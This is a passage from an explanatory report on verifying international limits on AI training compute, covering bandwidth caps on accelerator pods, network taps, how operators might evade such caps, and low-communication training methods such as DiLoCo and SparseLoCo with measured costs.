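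The choice between the best estimate and the safe bound can decide whether a site passes. Suppose an agreement set a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The best estimate for the site is half the limit, but the safe bound is five times the limit, so the verifier could not clear the site from the number of chips alone. If inspectors could confirm that the 16 islands had no links between them, the safe bound for a single job would fall to about a third of the limit, and the verifier could clear the site. The verifier could not clear it if each island had one 400-gigabit cable connecting it to the others.

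Best estimates are still useful for deciding which sites to inspect first. They should account for time lost to faults, which a safe bound leaves out. Meta attributed 35 interruptions of its Llama 3 run to switches and cables, and more than 200 to faults in accelerators and their memory.

Using the same utilization for clusters of any size also errs toward overestimating the largest possible job, which is the safer error. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, for three-month runs on H100-class equipment, moving data would begin to reduce utilization noticeably above about 10^28 FLOP. They consider their closed-form estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, so a verifier should hesitate to use that threshold to lower a ceiling.

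### Compared with current frontier models

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The best estimate for the example site's largest job is a tenth of that. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. The site could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in under six weeks, while an isolated island would need about 20 months.

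Many of these figures are uncertain because developers often don't publish the details. When Epoch AI inferred computation from benchmark scores for models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 "speculative."

The largest training run is probably bigger than Grok 4's by now. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If the largest run had grown at that rate since Grok 4, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. Individual models don't always follow the trend, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, even though developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments. A limit on the size of a single job would not restrict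 experiments that an operator could run separately on many islands.

Current sites could support much larger training runs than the known record. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the network allowed one job to use the whole site, a 90-day run at 40% utilization could reach 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the figure for Grok 4.

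Larger jobs need more bandwidth between islands, because more accelerators finish each batch sooner. Repeating the largest known training run, of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s, or 159 islands of 1,024. If every island held the complete model, each would need about 53 links at 400 gigabits per second with batches of 16 million tokens, or about 14 with batches of 63 million. Even with the smaller batches, the operator could do without roughly 95% of the links that a non-blocking network would provide between islands.

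## Can dividing a site or capping its links lower the ceiling in a way others can check?

Dividing a site into islands of accelerators lowers its ceiling only if the division is almost complete, because an operator can remove more than 95% of the links between islands and still train across them at nearly full speed. Several proposals would have operators divide their sites this thoroughly, splitting the accelerators into small islands, usually called pods, and leaving each pod just enough bandwidth to receive users' prompts and return the model's answers.

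A job using the entire example site of 16,384 H100s could perform 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the operator split the site into 128 pods of 128 accelerators with no links between them, the largest job could perform 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in the same period, far below the frontier. But pods that serve users need some outside connection, and the ceiling depends on how much traffic that connection can carry.

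### From fixed sets to capped pods

Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but can't easily be networked with other chips. The manufacturer would build in the restriction, so it could work in countries that don't admit inspectors. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal for American export rules, lists selling chips in fixed sets as one possible way to prevent unauthorized training. Fixed sets would not restrict the chips that operators already own.

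*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes restricting the network equipment rather than the chips. This would allow existing data centers to be retrofitted, but the verifier would need physical access. Each pod would have a switch with two positions, one allowing perhaps 1 megabit per second and the other the usual 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors and cameras could see which position the switch was in.

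Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one replica during most of the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They calculate the cap from the traffic that training and serving would each need:

- In ordinary training, a pod would send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second.
- Low-communication training might make exchanges 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller. The pod would then need only 13.1 megabytes per second.
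- Slowing even that run 100-fold requires a cap of about 131 kilobytes per second, which they round to 125, or 1 megabit per second.
- Serving the same model would need about 85 kilobytes per second, if the pod spent all its time reading prompts and each token took 17 bits.

The cap is therefore about 1.5 times what serving needs and about a hundredth of what the most communication-efficient training needs. The least certain number is the 100-fold reduction in the size of each exchange, because it comes from a fine-tuning experiment. The two reductions also might not combine fully. Scher and Thiergart call the whole calculation illustrative.

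They also consider a cheat who splits the layers of one very deep model across 128 pods. If each token required sending 5,000 activation values across each boundary, the capped link could carry 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, compared with about 2.6 million per second in Meta's run.

How much a 100-fold slowdown lowers the ceiling depends on the size of the site. If 128 pods trained together at about a hundredth of their normal speed, they would be only slightly faster than one isolated pod, so a cheat would gain almost nothing by joining them. A site with 10,000 such pods, or 1.28 million H100s, would still train as fast as about 95 pods at normal speed. In principle it could perform 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as Meta's largest Llama 3 run, although the enormous batches would waste some of that computation.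 To keep the same ceiling everywhere, an agreement would have to set tighter caps at larger sites.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a traffic cap on real accelerators, using two nodes in Microsoft's Azure cloud with two NVIDIA A100s each. A small program on each node read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a central database. The system raised an alert if traffic between the nodes exceeded 1 megabyte per second or added up to 2 gigabytes within an hour.

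| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Text answers from a 70-billion-parameter model | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | Bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Five-second videos | Below 1 megabyte per second, with longer pauses than for images |
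| DiLoCo training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, with no traffic in between |

Training and text serving differed by a factor of at least 200,000. Images came much closer to the limit, although the test requested only one every two seconds. At that rate, 700 kilobytes per second is 1.4 megabytes per image, so the limit would allow the node to send about 43 images a minute. A node that sent 700 kilobytes per second for an hour would total 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alert without breaking any rule.

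In the DiLoCo run, each node trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges. This reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still at least 150 times the alert threshold, so the system flagged them. The test shows that the monitor can detect a low-communication run when the operator doesn't try to smooth the traffic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also say that enforcing a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would stop forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Their totals support this better for ordinary training than for DiLoCo. The ordinary run's 10 terabytes took roughly 83 minutes to send at 2 gigabytes per second and would take 116 days at 1 megabyte per second, about 2,000 times as long. The DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours under the limit, only about 20 times as long as the ordinary run spent sending data without it. A pod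 with more accelerators would be slowed more, because it would finish computing sooner and then wait for the same slow link.

The prototype relies on software that the operator could easily falsify, and it has other limitations, most of which its developers point out. The models tested fit on one or two accelerators, whereas companies spread the models they serve over dozens. Traffic that starts and stops between two samples might not set off the rate alert, leaving only the hourly total to catch it. Loading a model before serving it exceeded the 1-megabyte limit. The tests left out much of what companies use accelerators for, including research experiments.

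A limiter on separate hardware would be harder to falsify. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that caps bandwidth at each server tray, one of the drawers in a rack. The prototype uses a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. They regard the prototype's success as further evidence that such limits are practical. The verifier would still need to control the card's software and ensure that no cable bypassed the card.

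### Lucid Computing's random router

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) describes a system that would let each pod transfer up to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. A pod is one NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack with 72 accelerators. The limit is a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's cap, so the design needs other ways to obstruct training. Lucid, an AI verification company, has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

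One way to lower the ceiling is to keep the pod's memory small. Lucid Computing assumes that today's frontier models have about 6 trillion parameters and that a cheat wants to train one with 60 trillion. At 8 bytes per parameter, the larger model's training state would take up 480 terabytes. Each rack has 13.5 terabytes of memory in its accelerators, or 30.5 counting the memory of its ordinary processors. Even with that extra memory, one copy of the model would need at least 16 racks, and the activations for every token would have to cross the capped links between them.

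The design also prevents pods from contacting one another directly. Instead, a router sends every request to a random pod. If a model is spread over 16 pods, a message meant for one part reaches a pod holding that part only one time in 16, so a cheater would have to send each message about 16 times.

Lucid Computing claims that training the 60-trillion-parameter model would take at least 350 times as long with the restrictions as without them. In its estimate, an unrestricted pod would train on 12,000 tokens per second. Each token crosses 15 boundaries between pods, once forward and once backward, at 32 kilobytes per crossing. If the cheater can compress this data fourfold, the traffic comes to about 0.24 megabytes per token, or 2.9 gigabytes per second for the pod, which is 23 times the cap. Sending everything 16 times raises the traffic to about 370 times the cap.

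Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, generated the analysis that contains this estimate, whose concluding summary gives a slowdown of only 100-fold. The analysis is cautious in some respects, for example in ignoring faults and the time pipeline stages spend idle, but its result depends heavily on a few assumptions.

**Who assigns pods to routers** can change the slowdown by a factor of 16. According to the analysis, an operator free to decide which pods sit behind which router could defeat the random routing, and the slowdown could then fall to about 25-fold. In Lucid Computing's example, a run of 10^27 FLOP on 10,000 pods would take about four years at a 370-fold slowdown but about 100 days at 25-fold. The proposed remedy is to let auditors assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly. After a reshuffle, a cheating operator would need 30 to 70 hours to move each pod's share of the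 model through the capped link.

**The assumed speed of the rack** is probably too high. The analysis uses a peak of 7.2 × 10^17 8-bit operations per second, which appears to be NVIDIA's figure for sparse matrices, where half the numbers are zero. Training normally uses dense matrices, for which the peak is half as high. Waiting for data slows a pod less when the pod computes more slowly, so this correction would halve the estimated slowdown.

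**The size of the model** matters most. The estimate covers only models too big to train in one pod. A pod could hold the training state of a dense model with 3.8 trillion parameters if it used all 30.5 terabytes of its memory. Training that model on 40 trillion tokens, the length of Lucid Computing's example run, would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Every pod would have a complete copy of the model, so the pods would need to exchange updates only occasionally. Random routing would hardly matter, because every pod would need the same update.

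Lucid Computing says that the cap and router would still prevent pods from training such models together efficiently. But if low-communication training can save as much bandwidth as Scher and Thiergart assume, the cap would not slow their lowest-bandwidth training run at all. That run needs 13.1 megabytes per second for a pod of 128 H100s. A GB200 rack computes roughly three to six times as fast as that pod, so it would need at most 74 megabytes per second, which is below Lucid Computing's cap of 125.

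The design might therefore deter a cheat from training a model with far more parameters than today's, but it is a poor way to enforce a limit set in FLOP.

### Why the proposed caps differ

The blog post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests another cap of 100 kilobytes per second for a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s. It bases this cap on the amount of text Google processes, which averages about 20 kilobytes per second per rack across all of Google's accelerators. The table compares the proposals, and each cap applies separately to incoming and outgoing traffic.

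| Proposal | Pod | Cap per pod | Cap per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* | Rack equivalent to about 100 H100s | 100 kilobytes per second | About 1 kilobyte per second |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 kilobytes per second | About 1 kilobyte per second |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 megabyte per second | 500 kilobytes per second |
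| Lucid Computing | 72 accelerators in a GB200 rack | 125 megabytes per second | 1.7 megabytes per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their limit by looking at the traffic their test produced, so nobody should apply it unchanged to pods of another size. The thousandfold difference between Scher and Thiergart's cap and Lucid Computing's has a clearer explanation. Both start from the traffic that serving needs, but they imagine different kinds of serving:

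- Scher and Thiergart's pod reads 40,000 tokens per second, based on Meta's published results. Lucid Computing's newer rack reads up to 450,000, about 11 times as many.
- Scher and Thiergart allow about 2 bytes per token. Lucid Computing allows about 12, to cover plain text, encryption and formatting.
- Lucid Computing allows for requests full of images, which raises the traffic from about 5 megabytes per second to as much as 60.
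- It then doubles the result to leave a margin, where Scher and Thiergart leave a margin of about 1.5.

The amount of traffic leaving a pod depends heavily on how the model's output is formatted. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), calculates the traffic from 256 accelerators that serve a model as efficiently as DeepSeek does. Together, the accelerators generate about 385,000 tokens per second. In the format that OpenAI uses to stream answers, each token travels in a package of about 250 bytes, so the traffic totals 0.77 gigabits per second. Without the packaging, at 2 bytes per token, it would be less than a hundredth of that. An operator could send bare tokens out of the pod and have a computer outside add the packaging.

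Serving has also become faster since Scher and Thiergart chose their cap. At the rate Cankaya uses, a pod of 128 accelerators would generate about 190,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 409 kilobytes per second, more than three times the cap. Either the operator would have to compress the text, which Scher and Thiergart think could reduce it to less than one bit per token, or the verifier would have to raise the cap, which would shrink the 100-fold slowdown in proportion.

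### The burden on serving

A pod must load a copy of the model before it can serve queries. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. Even at Lucid Computing's cap of 1 gigabit per second, loading a 6-terabyte model would take more than 13 hours, so replacing the model across a site would leave many accelerators idle for half a day or more.

Scher and Thiergart would let pods use their full bandwidth for a short time every 48 hours or so. At 400 gigabits per second, Llama 3.1 405B would load in 16 seconds. However, if the link works in both directions, the pod could send out a full set of updates just as quickly, so the fast link should carry data only into the pod. Sending out an update of that size under the ordinary cap would take 75 days, or 18 hours after 100-fold compression.

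Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that operators first place the weights on a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that the model is approved before passing it on. Companies that often release new versions would then need the verifier's approval for each one, and the two sides would have to agree on a way to identify a model without disclosing it.

The pod must also be big enough for efficient serving. According to figures Cankaya cites, DeepSeek generates answers with groups of 18 nodes. At eight accelerators per node, each group has 144 accelerators, too many for a pod of 128, even without the separate nodes that process prompts. Google's TPU 8i, which joins up to 1,152 chips for serving, would lose much of its advantage if the operator had to split it into pods of 128. Larger pods would solve this, but each could also train a larger model on its own.

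Random routing makes pods repeat calculations, a problem that Lucid Computing leaves mostly for later research. In ordinary serving, a pod can keep the results of its earlier calculations and reuse them when the same conversation continues. With a random router, the next message usually goes to a different pod, which must process the whole conversation again. Suppose an AI agent makes 50 requests and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The pods would read 100,000 tokens in total with reuse and 2.55 million without it.

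Agents pose another difficulty because they search the web and run programs, which Lucid Computing would forbid pods to do themselves. A computer outside the pod would carry out each search and send the result back as a new request. The company considers this the heaviest burden on developers, although it thinks ordinary text serving would need only modest changes. Fine-tuning, debugging and experiments with new software would be affected more.

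Images and video may need more bandwidth than a tight cap allows. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and supervising a few others more closely. An operator whose business is generating images would probably reject that, or ask for so many exceptions that the cap would no longer be much of a limit.

### Network taps

A cap limits how much data passes through a link but leaves no record of what the data was. With a network tap, the verifier can check later whether the traffic matches the work the operator declared. The tap can store only a hash of each piece of data, while the operator keeps the originals in case the verifier asks for them.

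Taps are cheapest at the edge of the site, where little data passes. Cankaya estimates the traffic of a 200,000-accelerator data center at about 600 gigabits per second. Equipment able to handle 100 times that traffic would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trading.

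Tapping the optical links between accelerators inside the site would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% of the price of the data center, or between $19 million and $140 million for one like Colossus 1. The taps would record only random samples, because there is too much data to store. Copper links, which connect the accelerators within an NVL72 rack, are harder to tap. Copying the signal takes active electronics and help from the companies that make the switches or cable components, and Cankaya expects at least a year of development before manufacturing could start. Taps between racks or pods also miss all traffic that stays within a rack or pod, and Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could fit in one of Google's TPU pods.

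In tests described in Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with a 32-core processor could hash the traffic of a 400-gigabit link as long as the packets were of realistic size. A DPU reached only about 162 gigabits per second. Amodo concludes that putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space in a data center.

Caps would largely remove that difficulty. If each of the 128 pods at the example site could send only 1 megabit per second, the total would be 128 megabits per second, and a single server could hash it all. At Lucid Computing's cap, the total would be 128 gigabits per second, which one server could still handle. A verifier that can persuade an operator to accept caps should therefore ask for taps as well, since they would add little to the cost.

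A cap gives only a rough idea of what a pod is doing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking broad totals, such as the share of computation that goes to training, is not enough to rule out secret AI development. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that operators could cap links within a year by removing cables and installing secure limiters, but that this alone probably wouldn't slow reinforcement learning much. Repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results with the recorded traffic would be a stronger check, so it is worth having alongside a cap. Cankaya proposes the same combination of taps and random sampling to distinguish training from serving.

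### How fast a divided site could be rejoined

If every pod has a two-position switch, a few people could walk through the hall and restore full bandwidth in minutes. Plugging cables back in would take longer.

At the example site, adding one 400-gigabit cable per pod would raise the 90-day ceiling from 3.9 × 10^23 to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming an exchange at every training step. Ten technicians could plug in the 128 cables in about an hour if suitable switches were ready. Full speed would require five or six cables per pod, or about 700 in all, which would take them most of a working day.

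Someone trying to evade the limits might link pods wirelessly. Scher and Thiergart point out that in one experiment, 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone connection, was enough to train a billion-parameter model across separate groups of accelerators. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Rejoining the pods quickly is of limited use to an operator cheating in secret, because the training still takes a long time. A run as big as Meta's largest Llama 3 run would occupy the whole example site for 67 days. If seals or cameras revealed the new connections within a week, the other parties would have about two months to respond. If inspectors came only twice a year, with no monitoring between visits, the operator could join the pods, finish the run and separate them again before the next visit.

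Caps offer much less protection against a government that openly leaves the agreement. Scher and Thiergart compare such an exit to the American withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. They also see an advantage in easy reversal, since states may be more willing to accept limits they can drop if they leave or if large training runs become safe. States that want a longer warning could require operators to remove the switches and optical modules that join the pods and store this equipment abroad. Rejoining the pods would then take the weeks or months needed to buy and install replacements.

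## How do low-communication methods reduce traffic, and what do they cost?

The less traffic a cheater needs for training, the tighter a bandwidth cap must be. Scher and Thiergart assumed that exchanges could be 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller than in ordinary training. Researchers have since trained models of up to 72 billion parameters with infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges, and measured some of the drawbacks in smaller experiments.

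### DiLoCo

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DiLoCo*. It works in rounds:

1. Every replica starts from the same parameters.
2. Each replica trains alone for H local steps on its own share of the text, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, called an outer gradient, sums up everything the replica changed in H steps.
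4. The replicas average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the shared starting parameters, and the next round begins from the result.

The second optimizer uses momentum, meaning it moves the parameters partly in the direction of earlier rounds' updates. Simply averaging the replicas' parameters worked much worse.

An outer gradient has one number per parameter, so a single exchange is as large as in ordinary training. The saving comes from making it once every H steps. If n replicas use an all-reduce, the average bandwidth each one needs in each direction is

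2(n − 1)/n × G / (c × H × t)

where G is the size of the uncompressed update, c is the compression factor and t is the duration of a step. The 16 islands in the earlier example needed about 2 terabits per second each to train a 400-billion-parameter model with an exchange at every step. With 500 local steps and no compression, they would need an average of 4 gigabits per second.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo mainly on a model with 150 million parameters. Eight replicas trained for 128 rounds of 500 steps and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same computation and a batch eight times the usual size reached 15.30. That comparison favors DiLoCo, because such a large batch was inefficient for this model. Ordinary training with the usual batch size and eight times as many steps used the same computation and reached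 14.72, but took eight times as long.

Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made exchanges rarer, which cut traffic 20-fold and increased perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model tested had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so these tests didn't show whether the method would work on large models.

### Spreading out the exchange

The formula gives an average, but in basic DiLoCo the whole update crosses the link at once while the accelerators wait. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the effect for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To keep accelerators computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second between replicas, and DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 13. Exchanging updates 300 times less often therefore reduced the required bandwidth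 by a factor of only 24.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this waiting in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divide the model into fragments of three layers and exchange the fragments at different times. Each fragment still travels once every H steps, but in a 24-layer model only an eighth of the update crosses at a time. The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit and blend in the averaged version when it arrives. In a 500-million-parameter model, the fragment could arrive up to 10 steps late with less than a 0.2% increase in loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce.

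In their simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, this kept the accelerators computing 95% of the time over links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The required bandwidth barely grew with model size, because larger models also take longer to compute each step.

They also trained a real model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data and the streaming version exchanged 11, yet both reached the same loss. Exchanging data less often reduced traffic by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits per number accounted for the rest of the 400-fold reduction. However, their standard setup had only two replicas, which is the easiest case for any method of this kind.

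DiLoCo also uses more memory, because each replica keeps a copy of the shared parameters and the second optimizer's momentum. This adds 66% to the memory needed for parameters and optimizer state. Streaming lets the operator keep most of this extra data in the server's ordinary memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the accelerators would then hold only about 2% more data than usual.

### Sending smaller updates

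The simplest way to compress an update is quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality with four bits per number, as long as the replicas added up the updates at full precision.

Sparsification sends only some of the numbers and treats the rest as zero. In the same experiments it did noticeably more harm than quantization, even when the replicas sent the largest values. Later methods reduce the harm with error feedback, in which each replica stores what it left out and adds it to the next update. Suppose a parameter should change by 0.4 each round, but the replica sends only changes above 1. If it keeps 95% of the unsent amount each time, the total grows from 0.4 to 0.78 and then to 1.14, so the replica sends it in the third round.

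SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo with sparsification, quantization and error feedback. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its largest use, training a model with volunteers over the internet. The software divides each large table of parameters into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change takes 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so each block takes 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

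Covenant-72B is better evidence for 100-fold compression than the fine-tuning experiment that Scher and Thiergart relied on, because roughly that much compression worked throughout a long pretraining run. But the run exchanged updates every 30 steps, so it does not show that training would still work if updates were both compressed 100-fold and exchanged 100 times less often.

The 146-fold figure also overstates the saving on downloads. Each replica in this system downloads every other replica's compressed update and adds them up itself, so it receives (n − 1)G/c instead of the 2(n − 1)G/n of an all-reduce. It therefore receives less data by a factor of

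2c/n

which is about 15 for 20 replicas. With 292 replicas, the saving from compression would disappear entirely, leaving only the saving from rarer exchanges. A central machine could add up the updates instead, but replicas choose different changes to send, so the sum would be less sparse than any single update.

### Training without waiting for every replica

A replica that breaks down or falls behind can hold up all the others at the next exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having each replica send its fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment as soon as one replica has sent its version, but waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text.

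In a test with eight replicas on two generations of Google's TPUs, the system did useful work 84% of the time when it waited for every replica to report. Acting on the first report raised this to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the brief wait brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight replicas used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. The model scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The method helps most when hardware fails. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, the eight-replica system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

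Google DeepMind (2026) reports using the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, close to the bandwidth the streaming simulations had predicted.

Another variant gives up exact agreement between replicas. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, replicas mix their parameters approximately while they continue to train, then interrupt training for a shorter exchange that brings the parameters closer together. The paper tests models with up to about a billion parameters.

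### Splitting the model itself

DiLoCo requires every replica to hold a complete model. At 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 0.6 to 1.2 terabytes, which rules out most individual contributors. Epoch AI describes two systems that avoid this requirement by splitting the model between participants. One of them, SWARM (2023), runs pipeline parallelism over the internet, with each participant holding a few layers.

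Waiting hundreds of steps between exchanges doesn't help here, because a token can't move on to the next layers until its activations arrive. SWARM instead relies on large models doing much more arithmetic per number sent. Protocol Models, from the company Pluralis Research, also compresses the activations by restricting them to a limited set of patterns during training, so up to 100 times fewer numbers can describe them. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter one through a network of volunteers.

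Without that compression, eight machines that split the Covenant model's layers evenly would have to exchange roughly 10 gigabits per second in each direction across each boundary. In the Covenant run, a machine with eight accelerators processed about 10,000 tokens per second on the whole model, so eight such machines with an eighth of the layers each would process about 80,000. The model represents each token as 8,192 numbers, and the estimate assumes two bytes per number. Compressing the traffic 100-fold would reduce it to about 0.1 gigabits per second, which a good office connection can carry, but nobody has yet shown that a model of that size can be trained well with that much compression.

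### The measured penalty

The best measurements of DiLoCo's effect on loss come from Charles and colleagues. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps. For each size and number of replicas, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then used the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of ordinary training on the same amount of text.

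| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Adding replicas worsens the result, but less so for larger models, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Two replicas can beat ordinary training because the second optimizer helps on its own. Even with a single replica, which saves no traffic, DiLoCo had a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at every model size.

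Whether the penalty keeps shrinking is less clear. The formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models imply that training with four replicas should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters. At 10 billion, its loss was still 0.29% higher, no better than at 2.4 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the larger models rather than running a full search, which may explain the shortfall. For eight replicas, the same formulas put the crossover near 10 billion parameters, but the study did not test eight replicas at that size. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with eight replicas and found that it matched ordinary training, but they compared benchmark scores, which are too noisy to reveal a 1% difference in loss.

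A 1% difference sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that making up the difference takes a lot of computation. One of the fitted formulas gives the loss for a model with N parameters and M replicas as

loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

To cancel the effect of training with M replicas, the developer has to enlarge the model by a factor of M^0.118. At 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so it rises by a factor of about M^0.24, or 1.6 for eight replicas.

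Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight takes 1.5 times the computation. Applying the same reasoning to the measured losses at 2.4 billion parameters gives about 1.25 times if the baseline is ordinary training and 1.35 times if it is DiLoCo with one replica. A developer with eight replicas can therefore expect to need roughly a quarter to a half more computation for the same quality, and perhaps less on a very large model.

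Extrapolating this to thousands of replicas is unreliable. Epoch AI extrapolates its figure to a sixfold penalty at 10,000 replicas, while the formula above gives nearly ninefold, and Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight replicas. The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 64, on the 150-million-parameter model. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much computation and lowered perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95. Ordinary training would also gain little from a batch that large, so DiLoCo is responsible for only part of the waste.

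Charles and colleagues tried up to 300 local steps between exchanges and found that loss rose with the length of the gap, though less so for larger models. Compression can also reduce efficiency, but there are no comparable scaling measurements for it.

### The largest runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was the first large test of DiLoCo over the internet. Up to 14 machines with eight H100s each trained the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP. They exchanged updates every 100 steps at eight bits per number. Each round took about 38 minutes of computation and 8.3 minutes of communication, so the H100s were computing 82% of the time.

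Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP at six operations per parameter for each of 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues describe it as the largest run of its kind as of March 2026. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200s could join, and an average of 17 machines contributed to each round. A program checked whether each machine's update improved the model's predictions and decided which updates to include. Machines computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so computing took up 94.5% of the time.

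That percentage measures something different from utilization in the earlier calculations. The batch size and the length of the computing phase imply that each B200 performed about 5.3 × 10^14 operations per second, only a third more than Meta obtained from each H100, an older and much slower chip. This may be partly because the 20-minute window was fixed, so a machine that finished early had to wait.

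The link speeds in the Covenant report are also hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. The report assumes that no machine downloaded faster than 500 megabits per second or uploaded faster than 110. At the stated compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it would take over two minutes, and downloading 19 of them would take ten minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each accelerator rather than each machine. If the downloads were spread evenly over the whole round, they would average about 240 megabits per second per machine.

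The table compares the internet-trained models with models trained in ordinary clusters, using test scores reported by Lidin and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25% on either. The computation figures are estimates based on parameter and token counts.

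| Model | Training | Parameters | Compute, in FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Cluster | 7 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | Cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
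| Llama 2 70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

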